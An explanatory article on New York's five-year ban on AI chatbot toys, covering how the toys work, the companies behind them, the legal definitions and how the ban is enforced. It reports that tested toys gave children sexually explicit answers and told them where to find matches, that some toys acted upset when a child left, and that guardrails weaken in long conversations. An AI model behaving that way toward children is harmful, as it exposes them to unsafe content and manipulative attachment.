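# New York's five-year ban on AI chatbot toys

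## What an AI chatbot toy is, and what New York did

On 24 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law that bans the manufacture, distribution and sale in the state of children's toys with a built-in AI companion. An AI companion is an AI system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship with its user. *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (King, 2026) lists talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots as examples of such toys. The ban starts on 22 February 2027 and expires five years later. It therefore does not cover the 2026 holiday shopping season, as the local news site FingerLakes1.com noted in *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026).

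### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Most of what makes a chatbot toy talk is outside the toy. The toy itself contains a microphone, a speaker, a battery and a wireless connection. In Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy, all of these are in one small box that zips into the bear. Another manufacturer sells, on its own, a device that makes any stuffed toy talk, which it calls a "conversational companion", according to Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back*.

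The rest of the work happens on remote servers, so a chatbot toy cannot hold a conversation without an internet connection. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tried to test Robot MINI, a $97 plastic robot whose seller claims that it uses ChatGPT, for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the annual toy-safety report of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. They could not test it because it did not stay connected long enough.

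When a four-year-old asks a toy bear why the sky goes dark at night, the bear's microphone has to be on to pick up the question. Toys differ in when they record. One toy that PIRG tested records while the child holds down a button. Another starts at a wake word, as a smart speaker does, and keeps recording for ten seconds after the child stops talking. A third records without a button or wake word, which the researchers discovered when it joined in a nearby conversation.

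Speech-recognition software then turns the recording into text. The rest of the system works from that text, so a transcription mistake can affect the answer. Miko 3, a small robot that responds to "Hey Miko", shows the transcription of the child's words on its screen. Several PIRG researchers saw it transcribe the greeting as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a shooting game for players aged 17 and older. When one of them told the robot to dance, it talked about dance moves in the game.

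The text travels over the internet to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which generates a written reply. Its developer has trained it on huge amounts of writing from books and the internet so that it can plausibly continue almost any text. The model splits the child's question into small pieces, processes them through a neural network and produces an answer one piece at a time. Most such systems choose each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

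The model usually receives more than the question. The toy maker can add standing instructions before the question ("you are a friendly bear, the child is four, keep it short") and the earlier turns of the conversation, which the model would otherwise lack. Miko 3 seems to leave out those turns in its ordinary mode. When a researcher told it that his favorite color was blue and immediately asked what his favorite color was, it replied that it did not know.

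A toy's guardrails, the measures meant to keep its chatbot from giving unsuitable answers, consist of the standing instructions and filters. A filter can stop a question before it reaches the model, or check the model's answer and replace it with a stock phrase. One of Miko 3's regular deflections is "I think a grown-up could help explain it better."

Harmless talk can trigger a toy's guardrails. Spichak (2026) reported that a five-year-old told a toy "I love you" and it replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Guardrails can also weaken during long conversations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This matters for chatbot toys because their selling point is that a child can keep talking to them.

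Whatever text survives the filters goes to speech-synthesis software, which turns it into an artificial voice, and the bear's speaker plays it.

Talking toys existed long before AI chatbot toys, and some already connected to the internet. In 2015 Mattel, the maker of Barbie, released a doll called Hello Barbie that was used in much the same way as a chatbot toy. A child held down the belt buckle and spoke, and the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server. The difference was in the server's software, which compared the child's words with thousands of lines prepared by human writers and sent back the best match. The doll could even bring up a detail from a conversation weeks earlier.

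But someone at Mattel could in principle have read everything the doll could say before the first one shipped, which is impossible with a chatbot toy. Its maker can only try out questions and hope that the answers are typical. Outside testers have the same problem, and Murray and colleagues describe their own results as simply a sample. The unpredictability is also part of the appeal. As the technology news site Ars Technica reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, PIRG's researchers observed that the toys "won't typically respond the same way twice", which can hold a child's interest for longer.

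### Who makes the toy and who makes the model

A typical chatbot toy involves at least two companies, though the box carries only one brand. The toy brand designs the body and the character, chooses the large language model, sets the guardrails and usually runs an app or website where a parent manages the toy. The model company sells access to its model, and the brand's software sends text to the model and gets text back.

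This arrangement makes the model easy to swap. Kumma came with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, but its owner could pick a different model on a web page, and PIRG's testers also tried it with one from the French company Mistral. The same bear can therefore start behaving quite differently with no change to its hardware.

Other brands are less open about which AI models their toys use. Curio, which makes a stuffed rocket named Grok, mentions OpenAI and Perplexity AI only in its fine print, in a list of companies that may receive a child's information. Miko names no model on Miko 3's packaging or product page, although a Google case study seems to imply that Google's Gemini model helps with the guardrails. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, complained in a January letter to toy companies that buyers learn too little about which models the toys use, how the makers tested them and what happens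 to the data.

When sellers do name a model, the name may be wrong. NBC News reported in *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* that some toy sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both OpenAI's and Google's systems.

Many brands also charge by the month. Miko's subscription, Miko Max, costs $14.99 a month or $99 a year and adds games, video and branded content from Disney and Mattel. The robot's screen shows children suggestions for some of this paid content whether or not the family subscribes. FoloToy was introducing a $4.90 monthly plan in late 2025, and Curio had announced one. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, found that some brands promote their toys as always-available companions but cap free use at 30 hours a month, or about an hour a day. A monthly fee makes some commercial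 sense because the brand has to keep paying for access to a model after it sells the toy. Common Sense Media objects that the fee ties a child's attachment to the payments.

### Adult models in toys for three-year-olds

In November 2026 a coalition of child-safety groups found a plush bunny on Amazon that could connect to ChatGPT. Its seller marketed it for ages 3 and up, but OpenAI's terms require ChatGPT users to be at least 13. Meta and xAI also set their minimum age at 13, and Anthropic sets its minimum at 18, according to Landymore in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

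These limits apply to people who use the companies' own chatbots. A toy brand instead pays for access to the model as a developer and builds a product on top of it, so the child never opens an account with the model company. *AI is not a Toy*, a statement from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes the same arrangement. Google's written rules are stricter and forbid developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Gemini.

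OpenAI says the developer is responsible. When Murray and colleagues asked about toys, the company pointed them to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual or violent content. It also said it gives developers some tools for detecting harmful material and monitors its services for violations. The researchers replied that outsiders can't tell whether toy brands are required to use those tools or whether they actually use them. OpenAI also confirmed that no one under 13 may use any of its models, which is hard to reconcile with letting other companies put the models into toys for small children.

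OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025 for breaking its policies, after PIRG published Kumma's conversations about sex and matches (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy later claimed to offer OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore lists three possible explanations: FoloToy's claim could be false, it could have opened a new account under another name, or it could be using one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download.

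Opening a new account would not have been difficult. PIRG's researchers signed up as developers with five model companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basics such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes. OpenAI responded that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs automated classifiers to catch harmful uses.

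R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on the toys, argues that companies with no child-safe chatbot of their own are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties". She seems to be right about the vetting, at least for four of the five companies. But a model for adults might still be made to respond appropriately in a toy. Curio lists OpenAI among its suppliers, and its rocket deflected most of the dangerous questions that Kumma answered in PIRG's 2025 tests. The toy brand's own guardrails evidently make a large difference, but most of the model companies did not ask about them at sign-up.

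### The products and the market

Six products recur in the argument over the ban.

- **Alilo Smart AI Bunny:** a plastic rabbit that Alilo markets for children as young as 3, with a chatbot that costs $4.99 a month.
- **GoLabs AI Panda:** a $120 stuffed panda which, like the Alilo bunny, gave PIRG's researchers sexually explicit answers in 2026.
- **FoloToy Kumma:** the $99 teddy bear, shipped from China, whose conversations caused the scandal of November 2025.
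- **Curio Grok:** a $99 stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12, unrelated to the AI model of the same name from xAI.
- **Ropet Kamomo:** a robotic pet with a camera as well as a microphone.
- **Miko 3:** a $199 robot on wheels for ages 5 to 10, with a screen for a face.

Miko is the easiest of these brands to find in ordinary shops, since Walmart and Costco both sell its robots. Its slogan is "Artificial Intelligence. Genuine friendship." Miko executive Ritvik Sharma told NewsNation, in *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, that the product encourages children to spend more time with friends and family and is not designed to attach them to the device alone.

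Prices vary more widely than they do among these six toys. The coalition that found the plush bunny counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499 (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026). Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. The count may be out of date, because Ulanoff reported on 3 December 2026 that Amazon had begun removing such toys and was introducing safety checks for new ones (*Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*).

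Sales of these toys are harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues put the number of AI toy companies in China at more than 1,500, but that is little evidence of how many toys they sell. Americans buy about 3 billion toys and games of all kinds each year. Chatbot toys are probably a very small part of that, though PIRG expects that part to grow.

None of the six products comes from one of the big traditional toy companies. Mattel withdrew an earlier, similar toy, Hello Barbie, after a public backlash over hacking and privacy. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, but that December Ars Technica still described AI toys from the partnership as a possibility. Mattel's characters do appear in one chatbot toy, through the branded content in Miko's subscription.

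In August 2026 WildBrain, which manages and licenses children's brands, bought Personality AI, a conversational AI company (Hill, 2026, *WildBrain Acquires Personality AI to Expand Kid-Safe Character Experiences*). If more owners of children's characters do the same, the next chatbot toys may speak in the voices of characters that children already know from television.

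## Which toys the ban covers

A toy with an AI chatbot may be legal in New York even if its maker advertises it for four-year-olds. The final text of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), defines a chatbot toy as an AI companion "embedded in or integrated with a children's toy", so the ban covers a product only if it is a children's toy and has an AI companion. The bill takes its definition of "children's toy" from a federal statute about chemicals in plastic, and its definition of "AI companion" from a 2025 New York law about chatbots that act as friends or partners.

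News reports have mostly described the first test. Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, wrote that the law applies to toys that have built-in AI and are marketed to children 12 and under. The second test is stricter than that description suggests, and it causes most of the uncertainty about which toys the ban covers.

### The federal test for a children's toy

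Federal law defines a children's toy as a consumer product that the manufacturer designed or intended for a child aged 12 or younger to use while playing. The definition is in 15 U.S.C. 2057c(g), which Congress passed in 2008 as part of a law on the safety of consumer products. The official text on govinfo lists four factors for deciding whether a product is for children of that age:

- what the manufacturer states about the intended use, including on a label, if the statement is reasonable;
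- whether the packaging, display, promotion or advertising presents the product as suitable for that age;
- whether consumers commonly recognize the product as intended for that age;
- the age guidelines that staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, issued in 2002, and any later version of them.

New York's bill refers to all of subdivision (g), so the four factors seem to be part of the definition. A court would then consider the toy itself and its marketing, as well as the age on the box.

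CPSC's *Children's Products* explains "children's product", a closely related federal term with nearly identical factors. It lists features that make a product more likely to count, such as bright primary colors, oversized buttons, animal or doll motifs and "play value", meaning that the product invites imaginative activity with no practical use. A stuffed panda has several of these features. The agency also considers what kind of store sells the product and on which shelf. This advice doesn't bind a New York court, but a judge would probably find it useful.

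The federal definitions of "children's product" and "children's toy" differ by one word, which could matter for robots that companies sell to whole families. A children's product is one "designed or intended primarily" for children 12 or younger, according to govinfo's *Definitions*. CPSC relies on "primarily" to exclude what it calls general use products, which people over 12 are at least as likely to use. The definition of a children's toy omits that word, so the state could argue that a family robot is a children's toy because its maker intended it partly for children. The maker could answer that this reading would also make every chess set and pack of cards a children's toy. Both arguments seem reasonable, and the text does not settle which is correct.

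Toys that a maker intends only for teenagers are outside the ban in any case, because the federal definition stops at age 12.

### The New York test for an AI companion

The second definition is in section 1700(4) of New York's General Business Law. It belongs to Article 47, which already requires AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not human. As the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) gives it, an AI companion is an AI system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". Platonic relationships count, so a toy that acts as a child's friend qualifies as easily as an app that acts as a girlfriend. But the definition goes on to specify how the system has to simulate the relationship:

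- by keeping information about earlier interactions and the user's preferences, to personalize the exchange and keep the user engaged;
- by asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct reply;
- by keeping up a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The word "and" joins the three items, so an ordinary reading requires a system to do all three. GeekRadar's *New York's chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) reads the definition this way. Two legal summaries, JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* and Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, also present the items as a single series, although Manatt calls the definition broad. Mondaq's *State companion bot laws* reads it more loosely, warning businesses that New York is likely to treat any product built for an ongoing, emotionally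 engaging relationship as an AI companion. That may be prudent advice, but it doesn't account for the three listed items.

Another recent New York bill supports the strict reading. In October 2026 Hochul signed a separate law on chatbots and children, as Holt (2026) reported in *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*. Its text is apparently that of Senate bill 9051-B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). That bill uses a much wider term, "covered AI companion", for any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It also lists unprompted emotional questions and the use of personal information from a previous session as separate unsafe features, and any one feature is enough for a violation. Legislators had this broad term available in the same year but kept the narrow one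 in the toy bill from its first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), to its last.

The definition of an AI companion also narrowed before it became law. A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in March 2025 included "asking questions" among the features of a companion. The enacted version requires unprompted questions about emotions, so a toy that only asks "Do you want another story?" would not meet that requirement.

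The state's best answer is probably to appeal to the ban's purpose. When the Senate passed the bill in June, its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, called "AI-powered toys" in general "a Twilight Zone episode come to life", according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026). But his example was a doll that takes advantage of a lonely child, which is close to what the narrow definition describes. A speech like this might help the state where the wording is ambiguous, but it is hard to see how it could justify reading "and" as "or".

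Legislators do not appear to have changed the definition in 2026. In early June, the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), its online copy of Article 47, still listed 7 November 2025 as the date of the latest revision. Bill 9051-B expressly leaves Article 47 unchanged.

### Memory, design and the exclusions

Even if a toy must have all three features, each is open to dispute. The memory requirement is the most important because the maker has the most control over it. The statute refers to information on "prior interactions or user sessions". A toy bear might keep track of a conversation while it lasts and erase everything when the child switches it off. If an earlier exchange in the same conversation counts as a "prior interaction", the bear meets the requirement, as does nearly every chatbot that can follow a conversation. If the statute means memory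 from one day to the next, the bear does not meet it.

The word "or" favors the state because it implies that interactions and sessions are different. The maker could point to the words "sustained" and "ongoing engagement", which fit a relationship of weeks better than one of ten minutes. Bill 9051-B is more exact, referring to information that the system acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. A court would have to decide what the vaguer wording in section 1700 means, and its decision could determine whether many toys are banned.

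The word "designed" is also hard to apply. Because a chatbot's replies are unpredictable, a toy may occasionally ask a child "Are you feeling lonely?" even though nobody at the company planned it. One such question probably doesn't show that the maker designed the toy to ask such questions. The toy's standing instructions would be much better evidence, as would a slogan about friendship or repeated tests in which the question keeps coming up.

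Some of the emotional behavior that alarmed testers may also fall outside the definition. According to Hughes, some toys acted upset when a child had to leave. The statute more clearly covers a toy that asks an emotional question, such as "Won't you be sad without me?", than one that makes a statement, such as "I'll miss you."

Section 1700 excludes systems that businesses use only for customer service or only internally, and systems "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance. It has no exclusion for toys, games or education.

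A 2026 New York law on online platforms, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition but adds an exception for game characters. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539*, the exception applies only if the character stays within its fictional world and does not start or encourage talk about the user's real life. The toy law has no such exception. A toy parrot that talks only about its pirate ship probably doesn't need one, because it never discusses matters personal to the child. Still, the state could cite the exception as evidence that legislators expected the basic definition to cover some fictional characters, since otherwise there would be no need to exempt them.

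### Five toys put to the test

**A plush toy that remembers the child.** GeekRadar imagines two bears that answer a question about dinosaurs in the same words. One plays a recorded fact, and the ban clearly does not cover it. The other remembers the child's favorite dinosaur and the next day brings up something the child was worried about. If it asks unprompted whether the child is still scared, it has the memory, the emotional question and the personal dialogue. A maker that sells it for ages 3 to 12, as Curio does with its stuffed rocket, has also conceded that it is a children's toy, so the ban clearly covers it.

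The ban probably doesn't cover **a toy that answers questions but keeps no memory**, even if the toy is for small children and runs on the same model as the bear that remembers. This could produce an awkward result for Miko 3. Its maker's slogan promises friendship, which is very strong evidence of a simulated relationship, but the robot could not repeat a PIRG researcher's favorite color a moment after he told it.

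If Miko designed the robot to forget this way in all its modes, it seems to fall outside the definition. But one failed test can't establish that Miko did so. A company might keep a child's preferences on its servers and use them to choose games or greetings without passing them to the chatbot. The court would need to know what Miko stores, what the robot does with it, and whether the robot asks about feelings at all.

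**A robot labeled for ages 14 and up but advertised for younger children** would not be exempt because of its label. The age on the label has to be reasonable, and "14+" would be hard to defend if the maker's website showed pictures of six-year-olds. The Amazon listings that promoted toys for three-year-olds under an age setting of 16 to 18 come close to this example. A court should have little trouble calling these products children's toys, and could then consider what their chatbots do.

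A robot that appeals equally to a ten-year-old and a fifteen-year-old is harder to classify. CPSC says some products for ages 9 and up may be general use products, because older children and adults like them just as much. But that advice depends on the word "primarily", which is not in the definition of a children's toy.

**A toy that talks only through a phone app.** The words "integrated with" presumably cover something that "embedded in" does not. A doll that connects to a phone by Bluetooth and plays the chatbot's voice through its own speaker seems a clear example, even though the software runs on the phone and a remote server. A harder case is a doll with no electronics, sold with an app in which the same character talks. A code on the doll's tag opens the app, but the doll works without it. The bill leaves unclear whether integration requires a technical connection or whether a shared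 character and package are enough, so a court would have to decide. The same app without a doll is outside the toy ban because there is no toy.

The separate device that makes any stuffed animal talk is a variation on this case. Its maker might call it electronics, and CPSC generally treats electronic devices as general use products. The agency makes an exception for devices that are decorated or sized for children, or marketed mainly to them. A device made only to give stuffed animals a voice would probably fall under that exception.

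An educational purpose does not by itself exempt a toy from the ban. Some of the AI toys that reporters and researchers tested were sold as spelling aids, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026). The maker of such a device could argue that children use it to learn, whereas the federal definition concerns what a child uses in play. This argument might work for a plain tutoring tablet, but it is much less convincing for a plush rabbit that teaches spelling through games. CPSC similarly treats a science kit for children as a children's product, but not full-size laboratory equipment, even when schools buy it.

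The maker could also argue that a homework helper is excluded because it provides "research assistance." A tool that helps a twelve-year-old look up the causes of the Civil War might qualify, but a toy also designed to be the child's best friend is not primarily a research tool. Bill 9051-B allows its similar exclusion only if the system cannot answer questions on other topics. Section 1700 has no such condition, so a device might still be excluded even if it sometimes chats about other things. Makers of many educational devices will never need either argument, because their devices don't ask children about their feelings.

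### Toys that work without the internet

Neither the bill nor section 1700 limits the ban to toys that connect to the internet. Section 1700 defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system and does not specify where the machine must be. The governor's office, quoted by TechSpot, described the banned products more narrowly, as toys that "use the internet to hold conversations with kids". That description fits the toys now on the market, whose conversations depend on remote servers.

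A toy bear could run a small language model on a chip inside it and store information about its owner. That model would be literally "embedded in" the toy. If the bear also asked unprompted emotional questions and kept up a personal dialogue, the ban would cover it as fully as a bear with Wi-Fi, even though running the model locally might improve the child's privacy. The maker could cite the governor's description as a clue to what the state meant to ban, but that argument would be weak because a press release cannot add a condition that the legislature left out.

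The description is also too broad in one respect, since it mentions none of the three features of an AI companion. The governor's advice to holiday shoppers is too broad as well. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* reported that she urged families to check whether a toy can carry on an open-ended conversation. A toy can do that, about volcanoes and planets for example, without being a chatbot toy under the law. The question is still sensible for a parent, and it is easier to answer in a shop than whether the toy will remember anything the next day.

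### Avoiding the ban by redesign

If the ban covers only toys with all three features, a toy maker can escape it by removing one. Memory is the easiest to remove because the toy maker controls what the model receives. It can leave out everything from earlier sessions and delete its stored profile of the child. To be safer from the ban, it could also leave out the earlier turns of the current conversation, though the toy would then be noticeably worse at conversation.

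Removing emotional questions is less reliable. The toy maker can instruct the model not to ask how the child feels unless the child brings it up, but models do not follow instructions perfectly, especially in long conversations. With that instruction in place, the maker could argue that any lapse was contrary to its design, but this defense would weaken if customers kept reporting lapses and the maker kept selling the toy unchanged.

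A maker might also ship the toy with its memory switched off and turn the memory on later through an update or a paid subscription. The bill does not specify whether a toy's status depends on what it does when it is sold. But if the maker had planned the update all along, a court could reasonably find that it had designed the toy as an AI companion.

Such changes would take away a selling point, because a toy that remembers a child is easier to market as a friend. They would also make the toys less likely to encourage attachment, which is presumably part of what legislators wanted. They would do much less to prevent the answers that made headlines, because the definition of an AI companion doesn't depend on whether a toy talks about sex or tells a child where to find matches. A toy that forgets every conversation could still give children dangerous answers without counting as a chatbot toy.

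The October law may close part of this gap. If bill 9051-B is its text, the law applies to systems that talk as well as those that write, whether or not they have a memory. The bill treats both sexually explicit output to minors and claims to have a personal relationship with the user as unsafe features. A redesigned toy could therefore be legal to sell under the toy ban while its chatbot still broke the October law.

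### Avoiding the ban by relabeling

Changing the age on the box is cheaper than changing the software, but it is less likely to work. According to CPSC's advice, a company can't take a product out of the children's category just by relabeling it. The label has to be reasonably consistent with how people can be expected to use the product. Pictures count as well as words, so a photograph of a small child hugging the toy can negate a "14+" printed beneath it. CPSC also suggests that manufacturers consult sales data and focus groups to learn how consumers see a product. In a lawsuit, the same records could show that a company knew children were playing with its robot.

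To leave the children's market, a maker would have to change its advertising as well as the label, and probably the design, and it might have to stop selling the product in toy shops. A high price helps, although CPSC has no fixed rule on cost. In describing adult collectibles, CPSC mentions limited production, intricate detail and fragility, and notes that owners often keep them in display cases. A delicate $400 robotic pet advertised to adults might qualify, but a $29 talking rabbit almost certainly would not.

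Some products for adults will still end up with children. The federal definition depends on what the manufacturer designed or intended, so a parent who gives a six-year-old a robotic pet made for adults does not turn it into a children's toy. But if enough parents do this, consumers may come to recognize the pet as a children's toy, which is one of the factors a court must consider.

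## What is forbidden, who enforces it and when

The ban applies to everyone in New York, but the clause that enforces it names only some of them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) puts the ban and the enforcement clause in sections 1801 and 1802 of a new Article 48 of the General Business Law. The Senate's bill 9051-B, which is also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* and is apparently the text of the October law on chatbots and children, creates an Article 48 with its own sections 1801 and 1802, so readers need the heading to tell the two articles apart.

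### The five forbidden acts

Under Section 1801, no one may "manufacture, exchange, hold for sale, distribute, or sell" a chatbot toy in the state. The ban applies to individuals and companies, along with their agents, employees, affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners.

The ban on manufacturing applies even to toys sold only outside New York, so a factory in Rochester could not make chatbot toys to sell in Ohio. A company that designs a toy in Brooklyn and has it made in Shenzhen probably does not manufacture it in New York, though it could still break the law by selling it in the state.

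"Hold for sale" covers unsold stock, so the state can act before a customer buys a toy. It is less clear whether a warehouse in Albany may store chatbot toys meant only for shops in other states. That depends on whether "in this state" describes where the company holds the toy or where it plans to sell it. The first reading seems more natural.

"Distribute" plainly covers wholesalers. It might also cover a charity that gives away fifty robots, since the text doesn't require payment. It probably doesn't cover a grandmother who gives one robot to her grandson.

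"Exchange" covers swaps and could also complicate returns. If a customer returns a broken chatbot bear to a shop in March 2027, the shop can give a refund or offer a different kind of toy, but replacing the bear with an identical one looks like a forbidden exchange.

People can still legally buy, own, use and repair chatbot toys. They can also bring one into the state for a child, for example after buying it in New Jersey. New York's older law on dangerous toys, the New York State Senate's *Hazardous toys and other articles intended primarily for use by children*, forbids importing such toys, but section 1801 doesn't mention importing. This omission helps businesses much less, because a company that imports toys for the New York market will soon be holding, distributing or selling them there.

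### Online and second-hand sales

Section 1801 does not mention the internet or shipping. An online seller in Texas might argue that it makes its sales in Texas, even when the customer lives in Queens. The state could answer that a sale to a New York customer is a sale in New York, or at least that delivering the toy there is distribution.

New York has already enforced another toy ban against online sellers. State law restricts toy guns that look real, and in 2015 Amazon, Walmart, Sears, Kmart and the online retailer ACTA agreed to pay more than $300,000 over such toys. Four months later, thirty sellers on Amazon's marketplace agreed to stop selling them to New York residents, Fortune (2015) reported. In 2025 Walmart settled again, over toy guns that other companies had sold through its website. Walmart had shipped nine of them to New York addresses, according to NY State of Politics (2025).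 These settlements make it likely that the attorney general will treat shipments into the state as covered by the chatbot toy ban, though they do not establish how a court would read it.

The ban has no exception for used toys or private sellers. A parent who sells a child's old Miko robot at a yard sale after 22 February 2027 seems to break section 1801 if the robot counts as a chatbot toy, though anyone enforcing the ban might not be able to penalize the parent.

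### What the attorney general can ask for

Only the attorney general, currently Letitia James, can sue under section 1802. She can ask a court for an injunction ordering the operator to stop and for civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day for each violation. She can also sue when an operator "is about to" break the law, so a company that has announced a launch date could face a lawsuit before its first sale.

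She can also ask for preliminary relief, a temporary order that stops sales while the case continues. This could matter a great deal for a seasonal product, because a final judgment might come long after the holidays.

The state has to show that the product is a chatbot toy and that the defendant did one of the five forbidden acts. It does not have to prove that the toy hurt anyone. Evidence that a particular toy is harmless would therefore be no defense, although it might persuade a judge to set a lower penalty.

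The text is less explicit about a defendant who did not know that a toy contained an AI companion. Under the hazardous-toys law, the state need not prove injury or knowledge. Section 1802 mentions only injury, so a defendant might argue that the state must prove knowledge. That argument is probably weak because section 1801 does not make knowledge a condition. The legislature also left knowledge out of the enforcement clause of an earlier ban, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition of the importation, manufacturing, distribution, or sale of yo-yo waterball toys* (2014).

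Article 48 also lacks two protections that companies have under the hazardous-toys law. Under that law, the attorney general normally has to warn a company by certified mail and give it five business days to respond before seeking an injunction. A company also has a complete defense if its toy complies with federal safety law.

### Whether the state can penalize a shop

Section 1801 forbids anyone to sell a chatbot toy, so the law "applies to online and brick-and-mortar retailers", as Hughes reported. But section 1802 lets the attorney general sue only an "operator", which the act defines as a person or business that "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy". This definition covers a toy brand that runs its toy's chatbot, but it may not cover a shop that sells the toy in a sealed box.

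The state would base its argument on the word "provides", because a shop that sells a child a talking bear also, in a sense, provides the AI companion inside it. This reading would also give more force to the ban on selling and holding for sale, which mostly shops do.

The shop has the better argument from the text. The act's definition of "user" excludes any "operator, agent, affiliate, developer, manufacturer, seller, reseller, distributor, or commercial provider" of the toy. If every seller were an operator, there would be little reason to list sellers separately. The list is not conclusive, because a manufacturer can also be an operator and the act lists both. Another point against the broad reading of "provides" is that it would make the father at the yard sale an operator, with a possible penalty of $15,000 a day.

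The legislature could have covered shops clearly, as other New York laws do. The hazardous-toys law lets the attorney general sue "any person, firm, corporation or association", and so does the toy-gun law (Justia, *Enforcement*, 2016). Because that enforcement clause is wider than the chatbot ban's, the toy-gun settlements with Amazon and Walmart are weaker precedents for penalties than for the reach of the ban.

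The mismatch looks like a drafting accident. Section 1801 uses nearly the same verbs as the hazardous-toys law. Most of section 1802 closely follows the enforcement clause of the 2025 law on AI companions, the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025), which also names only operators. Naming only operators works in the 2025 law because its duties fall on the companies that run the chatbots. The toy ban applies to more types of businesses, but its enforcement clause still names only operators.

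A marketplace such as Amazon is harder to classify than a shop because it may only list another company's toy, or it may also store and deliver it. Storage and delivery could count as holding for sale and distributing, but they don't obviously make Amazon the provider of the toy's AI companion. If the toy were the retailer's own brand, the retailer would be responsible for the chatbot too.

An operator is liable only if it has also done one of the five forbidden acts. A brand in China might run a bear's chatbot but sell the bears to an independent importer, who resells them to shops in New York. The brand could argue that it sold nothing in the state, and the shops could argue that they don't operate the chatbot. The state might answer that the brand distributed the toys through the importer, particularly if the brand knew they were going to New York. A brand that ships directly to New York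 families has neither defense, because it is both operator and seller.

The company that supplies the language model probably faces less legal risk than the toy brand. Even if a court decided that OpenAI "provides" the companion in a toy bear, OpenAI does not make, store or sell the bear.

### Another route to the shops

The attorney general can probably still stop a shop under an older, broader law. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law, in the New York State Senate's *General duties* (2025), applies to "any person" who engages in repeated or persistent illegality in business, whether or not they are an operator. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so selling chatbot toys to two customers may be enough.

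Under section 63(12), a court can order a shop to stop the violation and to pay restitution and damages. Restitution could mean refunds for customers, which section 1802 does not mention. The attorney general can also subpoena records, such as the shop's sales records. But section 63(12) does not list civil penalties among its remedies, so it would not by itself expose the shop to penalties of $15,000 a day.

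The state seems to have a stronger case than the shop, because section 63(12) refers to illegal acts in general, and selling a chatbot toy is illegal under section 1801 whether or not the seller is an operator. The shop could object, with some force, that the legislature chose to make only operators answerable for the ban. It could also point out that some New York statutes, including one on the New York State Senate's website, expressly treat repeated violations as persistent illegality under section 63(12), while Article 48 does not.

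The attorney general has used section 63(12) against a small retailer before. In *Gift & Luggage Outlet, Inc. v. People* (FindLaw), the state sued a shop over imitation weapons under both that section and the toy-gun law. The case is only a partial precedent because the toy-gun law already allowed a lawsuit against any seller. In a case over chatbot toys, the attorney general might have to rely on section 63(12) alone.

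Many disputes will probably never reach a judge. The attorney general may accept a written promise to stop instead of suing, and breaking that promise later counts as initial proof that the company broke the law. Sending a letter takes even less effort. Former attorney general Eric Schneiderman wrote to 190 retailers to remind them not to sell toxic toys, The Toy Book reported. A similar letter about chatbot toys might be enough to make a large chain comply, since it has little to gain from arguing in court over what "operator" means.

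Section 63(12) covers only business activity, so if the father at the yard sale is not an operator, the state has no evident way to punish his sale, even though it is illegal.

### How large the penalties could be

An operator that commits two continuing violations for 30 days would face a maximum penalty of $900,000, at $15,000 per day for each violation.

The difficulty is knowing when there are two violations, because Article 48 does not define one. Imagine that a toy company keeps 200 identical bears in a Buffalo warehouse. For 30 days it sells ten a day to New Yorkers and restocks every night. The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts:

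| What counts as one violation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The company's whole trade in the bear | 1 × 30 days × $15,000 | $450,000 |
| Each kind of forbidden act (holding for sale and selling) | 2 × 30 days × $15,000 | $900,000 |
| Each sale, on the day it happens | 300 sales × $15,000 | $4.5 million |
| Each bear in stock, on each day | 200 × 30 days × $15,000 | $90 million |

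If the court also counted the deliveries as distribution, the second figure would rise to $1.35 million.

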